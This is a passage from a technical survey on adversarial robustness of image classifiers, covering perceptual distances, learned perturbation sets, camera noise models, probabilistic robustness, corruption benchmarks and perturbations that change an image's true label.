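Training against the LPIPS ball gave broader robustness than training against pixel balls. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five of their test attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, recolouring, JPEG-based changes and a spatial attack. A classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 0.5%, one trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 12.3%, and one trained with LPIPS scored 32.5%, although its training included none of the five. This strongly supports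 the idea that one distance can cover several kinds of change. However, it is weak evidence about rotations of 30°, because the spatial attack bends the picture locally instead of turning all of it. Laidlaw and colleagues also leave out attacks that place a visible patch on an image, because these can be obvious to people without changing the true label.

LPIPS has trouble even with shifts like the moved line's. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) reports that it is sensitive to one-pixel shifts, which people can't see. This is probably because LPIPS compares features position by position, as pixel norms compare pixels. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) tested this with rotations from 22.5° to 180°. Deep distances that compare matching positions failed on slightly less than half of the cases, about as many as pixel distances did,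 while versions that discard position got nearly all the cases right.

If the distance ignored position everywhere, a 6 and a 9 would be almost zero distance apart. Finding a distance that matched the true labels perfectly would be as hard as finding a perfect classifier.

Learned distances are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, because they are neural networks. *E-LPIPS* (2019) shows how to make pairs of images that look completely different but have a small LPIPS distance, and pairs that look almost identical but have a large one. It proposes averaging LPIPS over many random transformations of the images, which makes an attack harder to build.

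Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, found the same weakness in every distance they tested, including older ones that don't use neural networks. They took 12,227 examples in which everyone agreed which of two distorted images looked more like a reference image, and altered the preferred one slightly to make a distance rank it second. Some attacks built against LPIPS also fooled other distances without access to their internals.

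If the ball contains an image that looks different from the original, the assumption that the label stays the same may be false for that image. A model can also pass every test within the ball and still fail on an image outside it that looks identical to the original. Pixel norms also have both problems, but at least anyone can work out by hand what a pixel ball contains.

### Learned transformations

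The definition based on transformations can be similarly extended to changes without a formula, such as snow. Robey and colleagues learn the transformation G from data by training a generative network on unlabelled images with and without the change. The network takes a clear picture x and a setting δ and returns a snowy version, with different settings giving different snow. They call G a model of natural variation and use it in the same way whether it is a known formula, as for rotation and scaling, or a learned network, as for rain, fog and haze.

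The classifier then goes through ordinary adversarial training, with G(x, δ) in place of x + δ. This improved accuracy over baseline methods by up to 30 percentage points on parts of ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet pictures with artificial snow, frost, brightness changes and similar corruptions. Robey and colleagues also combined two models to prepare a classifier for two changes at once, and reused a model learned on one dataset to train classifiers on another.

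The quality of G, the model of the variation, limits how robust the classifier can be to real changes. Robey and colleagues found that better models of the variation produced more robust classifiers, and there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on unrealistic snow to handle real snow. Proofs of robustness also depend on the quality of G. Robey's dissertation includes a method for certifying networks against real-world shifts. It bounds S-shaped activation functions with straight pieces and refines the pieces when the bounds are too loose.

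*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) brings the two definitions together. It trains a generator g that takes an image x and a latent vector z, a short list of numbers describing the change, using examples of images and their altered versions. The perturbation set is

{ g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This definition uses a norm ball of latent vectors z instead of images, and a generator turns each vector into an altered image. Standard gradient attacks can search the ball, and sampling z from a probability distribution instead gives a natural setting for probabilistic robustness. The budget ε limits changes to the latent vector rather than to pixels, so the image changes it allows depend on what the generator has learned.

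Such a set can include changes in weather and lighting that no pixel ball covers, but it still has few dimensions. If z has ten entries and the generator is smooth, the images it produces from one photograph form a set with at most ten dimensions, while a pixel ball around a 28 × 28 image has 784. Adding faint independent noise to the pixels therefore almost always gives an image outside the learned set, just as it gives one outside the set of shifts of the white line.

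## Sensor noise and other unstructured perturbations

An unstructured perturbation is a change to an input that is limited only by its size or its probability distribution and that no named transformation, such as a rotation, shift or blur, describes. Sensor noise is the most familiar example. It makes two photographs of the same still scene, taken a moment apart with the same camera, differ slightly at most pixels.

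### Where camera noise comes from

The European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras (EMVA, 2021) describes how a pixel turns light into a number. Photons hit the pixel during the exposure, and some of them each release an electron. The camera converts the collected charge into a voltage, amplifies it and rounds it to a whole grey level. The gain K is the number of grey levels per electron, so with K = 0.1 a pixel that collects 100 electrons gets the value 10.

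Noise enters a digital image at three points. Photons arrive at random moments, so the number of electrons a pixel collects varies between exposures. This number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. An average of 100 electrons therefore has a standard deviation of 10, or 10%, and an average of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. This variation is called shot noise, and *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out that even a perfect sensor would have it. The electronics then add read noise, which doesn't depend on the light and which most models treat as Gaussian with standard deviation σ_read. Finally, rounding the signal to steps of size q adds an error of up to q/2 in either direction, with variance q²/12.

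The three sources are independent, so their variances add. For a pixel whose noise-free value is s,

variance = K·s + σ_read² + q²/12.

The first term comes from the Poisson distribution. An electron count with mean s/K also has variance s/K, and multiplying the count by the gain K multiplies its variance by K², giving Ks. *Image Restoration with Signal-dependent Camera Noise* (2012) uses the same three terms. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) plotted variance against brightness for three cameras, found straight lines, and estimated K from their slopes.

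With K = 0.1, σ_read = 0.5 and q = 1, a dark pixel of value 10 has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.08 = 1.33, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 levels. A bright pixel of value 200 has a standard deviation of about 4.5. In ordinary image files, the dark pixel is noisier than the bright one, because the files store values after gamma correction, which stretches the dark end of the scale. With the usual exponent of 2.2, the standard deviations become about 3.1 levels for the dark pixel and 2.3 for the bright one.

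Measured read noise has more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce. The EMVA standard assumes that noise is independent between pixels, and states that colour interpolation, denoising and sharpening break this assumption. Most photographs have been through at least one of these steps. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) describes banding, where all the pixels in a row share one random offset.

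In very dim light, noise stops averaging to zero. The camera subtracts a recorded black level, the value that the sensor gives in darkness, and any error in that number shifts the whole raw image by the same amount. Brightening a dark photograph a hundredfold then turns a tiny shift into a visible colour cast. Unlike the rest of the noise, this shift can be described simply with one parameter, much like a brightness change.

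### A distribution, not a transformation

A proof of robustness to rotation gives no information about robustness to noise. Suppose a toy classifier answers "digit" when more than half of an image's pixels are exactly black. A quarter turn moves the pixels without changing their brightness, so the answer stays the same. But if 80% of the pixels are black, sensor noise of a few brightness levels brightens nearly half of those, which leaves just over 40% of all pixels black and changes the answer.

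Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 to an image gives a different result every time, whereas rotating it by 10° always gives the same result, so "noise at level σ" refers to a probability distribution over images.

Requiring the same prediction for every possible draw of the noise would be too strict. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so before clipping it can turn an image into any other image, and only a classifier that always gives the same answer would pass. An evaluator could instead fix one noise pattern v and vary its strength t. Then x + tv is a specific transformation with one parameter, but a proof would cover only a single line of images, and the next exposure would have a different noise pattern.

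### How much noise fits inside a distance ball

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on n values has an ℓ2 length close to σ√n, because each squared change averages σ². On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 8/255 has a length of about 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The standard deviation of this length is only about 0.02, so practically every draw falls outside the ball of radius 0.5.

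The noise almost always falls outside the ℓ∞ ball too. At the usual budget of 8/255, about 970 of the 3,072 values exceed the limit. Even with a budget of three standard deviations, 24/255, each value has a 0.27% chance of exceeding the limit, so about eight values per image do, and only one draw in 4,000 stays within the ball.

Fainter noise does fit within these limits. At σ = 2/255 the ℓ2 length is about 0.43, and about 82% of draws also stay within 8/255 at every pixel. But larger images are more likely to have some values over the per-pixel limit. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so at σ = 1/255 about ten of them typically exceed the ImageNet budget of 4/255, even though both limits are four standard deviations.

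These calculations are about what a proof would cover. A classifier that fails on some inputs in the ball may still handle noise well, because those failures may require carefully chosen changes that noise almost never produces.

### Why random noise does less damage

Suppose the decision boundary is flat around the point where it is closest to an image. Only the part of a change that points straight at the boundary brings the image closer to it. An attacker puts the whole change in that direction, while random noise is spread over all d dimensions. The part of the noise along any one direction is typically 1/√d of its total length, so noise has to be about √d times as long as the best attack before it is likely to cross the boundary. This factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

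*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this relation and extended it to an attacker who picks the worst change within m randomly chosen directions. The attacker needs a change of length about √(d/m) · r. If m is 1% of d, this change is only ten times the minimum and may still be too small to see. Noise that is mostly random can therefore be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

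The proof also works for curved boundaries, provided they are nearly flat over the distance the noise moves the input. A sphere of radius R bends away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R) at a sideways distance s. Here s is about √d · r, so the bend is about dr²/(2R). The theorem for fully random noise requires R to be at least 5dr, which keeps the bend to at most a tenth of r. For CIFAR-10, this means a radius of more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were very accurate for several deep networks, which suggests that real boundaries are often very flat.

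Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested how often random changes cause errors on images that are vulnerable to adversarial attack. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random changes, up to a set multiple of the length of the successful attack. When the changes could be up to twice as long as the attack, at least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer for 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94% of images, but random changes up to ten times as long changed the answer for only 2.5% of those images.

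They also proved that, for a flat boundary, the chance that one random change of up to k times the minimum length crosses it is at most

½ · (1 − 1/k²)^(n/2).

For k = 10 and n = 3,072 this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should find errors on at most 0.02% of images, far below the measured 41%. Probably either the gradient attack missed closer errors on many images, or the boundaries bend towards the images, which the flat model ignores. The flat model explains why noise is comparatively harmless, but it can badly underestimate how often noise causes errors.

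Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples or to certify that there are none. This is true for the network itself, but randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its majority vote can be stable even when the network has rare errors nearby.

### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

If the boundary is flat, an evaluator can estimate the distance to it from the error rate in noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the formula

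distance to the nearest error = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The geometry is the same as in the derivation of the smoothing radius.

If the noise level is σ = 0.1 and the error rate is μ = 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does. In three dimensions, a typical draw has length 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the error. On a CIFAR-10 image it has length 5.5, and on a 224 × 224 colour image 39, nearly 170 times the distance to the error. A model can therefore label 99% of noisy images correctly and still have an error much closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is.

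Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks by finding the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate and comparing it with the distance to the closest error that PGD could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lay near the predicted line. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a photograph of a panda to be labeled "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so one can't infer the distance to the nearest error of any kind from the error rate for a single label.

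The nearest error can also be farther away than the formula predicts. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong only on images more than 5.71 from the original. About 1% of noise vectors with σ = 0.1 are that long, so the error rate is again 1%, but the nearest error is 5.71 away instead of 0.23. A real exception to the formula is an adversarially trained MNIST network, which became more robust to small worst-case changes without becoming more accurate in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that isn't close to flat.

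The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for every shape of boundary, but it concerns the noisy images instead of the clean one. If the error rate in noise is μ, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images have an error within −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For any model with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23, so at least half of the noisy images have small adversarial perturbations. In the imaginary case, the typical noisy image is 5.54 from the original and only 0.17 from an error, which is within the bound. Whether the clean image also has a small adversarial perturbation has to be tested empirically, but for ordinary networks it usually does.

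Evaluators can use this connection to check a defence with little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that only hid their gradients from attacks, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A claim that a defence increases the distance to the boundary is suspect if the defence doesn't improve accuracy in noise, although the MNIST network shows that such a claim can be true.

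### Probabilistic robustness

Because noise is a distribution, probabilistic robustness is the natural way to measure its effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write it for an input x with true label y as

PR(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ comes from a stated distribution confined to a norm ball of radius γ.

An evaluator can estimate accuracy under random noise by drawing noisy copies of an input, running the model on each, and reporting the share of correct answers. If 990 of 1,000 copies are correct, the estimate is 99.0%, with a margin of about 0.6 points at 95% confidence. If all 1,000 are correct, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing by plain sampling that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million draws with no errors.

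In 2019, Webb and colleagues introduced a method for estimating the probability of rare failures by splitting them into more likely steps. It might estimate how often noise lowers the model's margin below a first threshold, then how often noise that does this also lowers the margin below a second threshold, and so on until the margin reaches zero. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of failure. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million, and each step needs only a modest number of samples.

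Two common ways to summarize a test set are to average PR over the images and to count the images whose PR is at least 1 − ρ, for some tolerance ρ. If one image has a PR of 100% and another has a PR of 90%, the average is 95%, but only half of the images pass at ρ = 1%. The second score is more useful when every input must be reliable.

PRBench compares 13 training methods across 229 models, which cover ten architectures and seven datasets. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the average PR under uniform noise, which changes every value by a random amount up to γ. These averages include only images that the model labelled correctly without noise.

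| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | PR, γ = 0.03 | PR, γ = 0.08 | PR, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 47.1% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 70.5% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 96.2% | 85.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.9% |

At γ = 0.03, close to 8/255, the standard network keeps 97.6% of its correct answers under random noise but none under AutoAttack. Training with uniform noise improves the first figure but leaves the second at zero. The adversarially trained network scores 46.3% under AutoAttack and also has the highest probabilistic robustness (PR) in every column. It also did best under Gaussian and Laplace noise, even compared with networks trained on that noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically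 at PR.

The figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because each model's PR leaves out the images it misclassified before noise was added, and adversarial training leads to many more of these errors. Multiplying accuracy by PR gives the share of all test images classified correctly both before and after the noise. At γ = 0.03, this share is 93% for standard training and 84% for adversarial training. At γ = 0.08, it is 90% for training with Gaussian noise and 82% for adversarial training, and at γ = 0.12 these two methods are level at about 80%. On these numbers, training with Gaussian noise looks like the better choice for a camera that nobody is attacking. Leaving out the initial errors makes sense if the aim is to measure stability alone.

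### When nobody knows the distribution

PR depends on the assumed distribution, and few evaluators have measured the noise their system will encounter. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions and reports the lowest PR across the set, called NPPR.

NPPR can't exceed the PR for any distribution in the set. It also can't be lower than adversarial robustness, because a model that makes no errors in the ball makes none under any of the distributions. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same change, and a different one can be used for each image, NPPR equals adversarial robustness. The set has to exclude such cases for NPPR to add anything to adversarial robustness.

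Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution by training a small network that outputs a mixture of up to 12 Gaussians. They draw a coarse perturbation from the mixture, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and squash it into the ball. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's margin. They then estimate NPPR by drawing new perturbations for test images.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, PR was 97.2% under uniform noise and 95.3% under Gaussian noise, but the estimated NPPR was 76.3%. Robustness was 3.1% against a three-step PGD attack and 0% against AutoAttack. On TinyImageNet, the gap between PR under uniform noise (95.2%) and NPPR (53.2%) was larger. The choice of perturbation distribution can therefore greatly affect measured robustness even when the size limit stays the same.

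These estimates are not guaranteed lower bounds, since the search may miss the worst distribution. A distribution that can adapt to each image should do at least as much damage as one that can't, because it could ignore the image. But at 16/255 the adaptive version gave an NPPR of 84.2% and the fixed one 73.3%, so the adaptive search must have missed the worst distribution.

The distributions are also designed to cause errors rather than taken from camera measurements. Their smooth, enlarged patterns don't look much like shot noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel. Someone who knows a particular camera's gain and read noise could use the variance formula to define a much narrower set of distributions, and the lowest PR over that set would better measure robustness to that camera's noise.

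### Common-corruption benchmarks

Most tests of everyday image damage use a fixed list of corruptions. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, or 19 in its extended version, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. The usual score is accuracy averaged over this chosen mix of corruptions, with no search for the worst case.

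The list includes both named transformations, such as contrast changes, and unstructured perturbations, such as Gaussian and shot noise, which the rest of the field treats separately. A single average over the list can hide opposite effects. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network with Gaussian noise, and its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 67.5% on shot noise but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast change, from 85.7% to 55.3%.

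How noisy images are stored can affect accuracy as much as the noise does. ImageNet-C's public files are JPEGs, and compression subtly alters the noise. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the network trained with Gaussian noise scored 57% when Ford and colleagues added the noise directly and 10% on the compressed files, though people can hardly see the difference. Averaged over all severities, training with noise improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points on uncompressed images and by under 4 points on the public files. Many real cameras also compress their pictures, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to performance in practice. The gap also shows that robustness to one noise distribution can fail to carry over to a very similar one.

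Very strong corruptions can also make the true label uncertain. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. At the lower levels, CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly from severity 3 onward under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 onward under shot noise.

Newer work applies the same approach to models that answer questions about images. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses ImageNet-C's corruptions to build a repeatable test across many benchmarks for these models. Saxena and colleagues found in their own work that robustness doesn't simply increase with the number of parameters.

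ImageNet-C was meant to test how networks trained on clean photographs cope with corruptions they have never seen. Its main problem now is that models trained on billions of web images have already seen plenty of noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and easily found some resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Scores among 58 models on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, so the benchmark barely separated good models.

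Their replacement uses six artificial distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of tiny photographs or from bent vertical lines. A large vision transformer that scored 99.8% on clean images in the 16 classes scored 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on pictures covered with stickers. After training on the same distortions, it scored 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the stickered pictures. So the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify many more of the objects, and much of the original weakness came from unfamiliarity with the distortions.

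Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better than that person on stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark patches. People beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people were well ahead of models on distorted images generally. The models tested date from 2024 or before, so current models probably compare better with people.

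## Small perturbations that change the correct label

Robust error uses the original label as the correct one everywhere in the ball, even when a small change to the image has altered its true label. Other definitions of failure treat such images differently.

### Three meanings of failure

Let c(x) be the true label of any input x, altered or not. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that researchers compare a model's answer on an altered input x′ with three different things:

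- Under the prediction-change definition, the model fails if f(x′) ≠ f(x), its own answer on the original.
- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it fails if f(x′) ≠ c(x), the original's true label.
- Under the error-region definition, it fails if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), the true label of the altered input.

Suppose each input is a single number x, the true label is sign(x), and the classifier outputs sign(x − 0.2). The classifier is wrong only between 0 and 0.2. The table applies the three definitions to five changes.

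| Change | Classifier's answers | True labels | Prediction changed? | Differs from original label? | Differs from new true label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.1 | + then − | + then + | yes | yes | yes |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | − then − | − then + | no | no | yes |
| −0.1 to 0.3 | − then + | − then + | yes | yes | no |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | − then + | + then + | yes | no | no |
| 0.1 to −0.1 | − then − | + then − | no | yes | no |

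In the third row, the classifier correctly changes its answer, but two of the definitions count this as a failure. In the second row, it wrongly keeps its answer, and only the error-region definition counts this as a failure.

The definitions also give different scores. If inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1, the classifier fails on 10% of inputs under the prediction-change definition, 15% under corrupted-instance and 20% under error-region. A perfect classifier, sign(x), fails on 10%, 10% and 0% respectively.

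The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if no allowed change alters the true label. All three definitions agree if the model also labels every original input correctly.

Diochnos and colleagues show how much the definitions can differ, using strings of random bits. Suppose the true label is 1 when two particular bits are both 1, but the learned rule also requires 18 other bits to be 1. Changing the learned rule's output takes ten flips on average, so it looks very robust. But three flips are always enough to cause an error. Setting the two relevant bits to 1 takes at most two flips and makes the true label 1. The learned rule still outputs 0 unless the other 18 bits are all 1, and in that case flipping one of them causes an error.

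### Constant and exact robustness

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, uses more descriptive names for two of these ideas. A model is constant-in-the-ball robust at x if it gives every point in the ball the true label of x, c(x). It is exact-in-the-ball robust at x if it gives every point x′ in the ball its own true label, c(x′). The robust error that leaderboards report measures constant-in-the-ball robustness.

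The constant and exact versions can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose an input has three random bits, the true label is 1 only for 111, and an attacker can flip one bit. Under the constant version, a perfect classifier fails on half of inputs, because one flip changes the true label of 111 and of the three strings with a single 0. A classifier that always answers 0 fails only on 111, which is 12.5% of inputs. Under the exact version, the perfect classifier never fails, and the classifier that always answers 0 fails on half of inputs.

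Researchers mostly use the constant version because the exact version needs true labels for altered inputs, which ordinary datasets don't contain. Those labels can also be impossible to infer from the data. Suppose two bits are always equal in the training data, and the label always matches them. The true rule might depend on either bit, so the data can't determine the correct label after an attacker flips one of them. Gourdeau proves that random labelled examples alone are not enough to learn any non-trivial class of rules exactly in the ball for every data distribution, even when the attacker can flip only one bit.

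Gourdeau recommends choosing a definition to suit the problem. The constant version is reasonable when classes are well separated, such as boats and dogs in CIFAR-10. It is less reasonable for handwritten digits, where a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

### Sensitivity and invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of adversarial example, both within distance ε of an input x that the model labels correctly. A sensitivity adversarial example changes the model's prediction, while the true label is assumed to stay the same. An invariance adversarial example changes the true label to another valid class, while the prediction stays the same. In the table above, moving from 0.3 to 0.1 gives a sensitivity example, and moving from −0.1 to 0.1 gives an invariance example.

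The limit ε matters for invariance examples too. Without it, an attacker could start from an 8 and present any image of another digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

An earlier version of this work, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), describes some simple cases. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no sensitivity examples, but every input with a different true label is an invariance example. A more realistic digit classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This makes it highly robust in the ℓ∞ norm, but someone can add the missing strokes of a 4 to a picture of a 1 in a grey just below 0.5. People see a 4, while the classifier reduces the picture to the same black-and-white 1 as before.

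A classifier can also be both too sensitive to changes that preserve the correct label and too insensitive to changes that alter it. Jacobsen and colleagues used points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that uses a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of its coordinates. If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in all ten ignored coordinates, adding 0.83 to one of them moves it to the outer sphere, since √(1² + 0.83²) is about 1.3, but the classifier still labels it "inner". A point on the outer sphere can move along that sphere, shifting some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly labels it "inner". Testing only for sensitivity would therefore find the errors that start from the outer sphere but miss those that start from the inner sphere.

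### Why changing the budget doesn't solve the problem

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε makes robustness within a pixel ball enough to prevent both kinds of error:

1. A distance is aligned with the true labels if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label.
2. Pixel norms are not aligned. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an ℓ2 change of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible.
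3. So there is some input x whose nearest differently labelled input, x₂, is closer than another input x₁ that has the same label as x. Let ε* be the distance from x to x₂.
4. If ε is smaller than ε*, the ball contains neither of them. A model can be robust in this ball and still mislabel x₁, which is a sensitivity error.
5. If ε is ε* or larger, the ball contains x₂. A model that is robust in this ball must give x₂ the label of x, which is an invariance error.

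For example, the ℓ2 distance from the vertical white line discussed earlier is about 7.5 to its copy moved by one pixel and about 7.3 to the horizontal line. Robustness at ε = 7 guarantees nothing about the moved line. Robustness at ε = 7.4 doesn't either, and it forces the model to label the horizontal line as vertical.

Step 5 is stronger than step 4 because robustness in a large ball guarantees an invariance error, while robustness in a small ball only leaves a sensitivity error possible. The argument shows that training for robustness in a pixel ball isn't sufficient. It doesn't show that every model has to trade one error for the other, since a perfect classifier makes neither.

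An aligned distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance for digits, we can store one example of each digit and label every new image by its nearest stored example. The nearest example always has the correct label, so ten stored images are enough to classify every digit perfectly. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

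This result shows that no distance is right for all pairs of images, however far apart. A certificate for a small ball requires only that every image within ε has the same correct label. Whether the usual values of ε meet that condition is an empirical question.

### Features that are too robust

If overly robust models make such obvious mistakes, it may seem odd that they score well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a toy model. Each input belongs to a class z, which is +1 or −1, and contains three kinds of number:

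- x₁ = z/2. Its sign is the true label, and no change smaller than 0.5 can alter it.
- x₂ is +1 or −1. In the world at large, it matches z only slightly more than half the time.
- Each of the remaining d numbers is random noise with a faint trace of z, of size 1/√d.

People who assemble datasets tend to leave out odd examples. In the model, this means that x₂ matches z much more often in the dataset, say 95% of the time, and the other numbers are less noisy.

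A classifier that maximizes ordinary accuracy on this dataset also uses the many features that are each weakly correlated with the label. Changing all of these features by an amount of order 1/√d can flip its prediction, so the classifier is too sensitive.

Consider a classifier that outputs sign(x₂). It is correct on about 95% of the dataset, and because x₂ is always 1 or −1, no change of up to 0.99 can flip its output. Its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is therefore also about 95%. But changing x₁ by just over 0.5 flips the true label, so every input has an allowed change that makes this classifier wrong, and its exact-in-the-ball accuracy is 0%. A classifier that outputs sign(x₁) always outputs the true label, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is 0%.

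Tramèr and colleagues suggest that real digits have features like x₂. The number of bright pixels probably has little to do with whether a scribble is an 8, but on MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and noise of 0.4 doesn't change that number. One remedy is to vary such features at random during training so that the model can't rely on them.

### The MNIST study

To test whether robust networks make invariance errors in practice, Tramèr and colleagues produced altered digits without using any model. For each of 100 test images, their program rotated training images of other digits by up to 20°, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, and sheared and resized them to find the closest match. For the ℓ∞ attack, it then moved the value of every pixel in the original as far towards that match as ε allowed. The program paired only certain digits, for example turning a 1 only into a 7 or a 4.

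For the ℓ0 attack, the program found the pixels that differed strongly between the two images, grouped them into regions, tried different combinations of regions, and used a generative model to choose the most convincing result. Successful images had about 26 of their 784 pixels changed.

One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new label.

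| Attack | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

So even at 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, some balls contain images of a different digit.

One tested network was proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. For images altered by the automated attack, the paper reports 60% agreement in the introduction and 63% in the results. The 63% figure fits the other numbers better, because the network gave 96% of these images their original label and people relabelled 37% of them.

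The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels. People relabelled 88% of the images altered by hand, so any network that never changed its answer within this ball would also score about 12% on them. The low score is therefore due almost entirely to the choice of radius, and we can learn little from it about this network in particular.

Networks trained at small budgets provide better evidence that robust training causes harm. Training at ε = 0.1 doesn't require a network to ignore changes of 0.3 or 0.4, but networks trained this way still agreed with people less often on the relabelled images than an undefended network did. Agreement fell further as the training budget rose. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training improved agreement, but networks trained at large budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

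### Do the usual budgets for photographs change labels?

MNIST is unusual and a budget of 0.4 is very large, but Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. They expected the problem to appear on other datasets as defences improved.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, tested this on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled these attacked images at their own pace, marking their confidence in each answer as low or high, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a vision-language model, also labelled the attacked images.

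The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of these four judges chose the original label, or if one judge chose it with high confidence. This rule is lenient, because an image can pass when three of the four judges get it wrong. Even so, 727 of the 2,629 images failed. In 39% of these, most of the judges made the same mistake as the model, such as seeing a dog in a picture that was originally of a horse. The rest showed no clear object.

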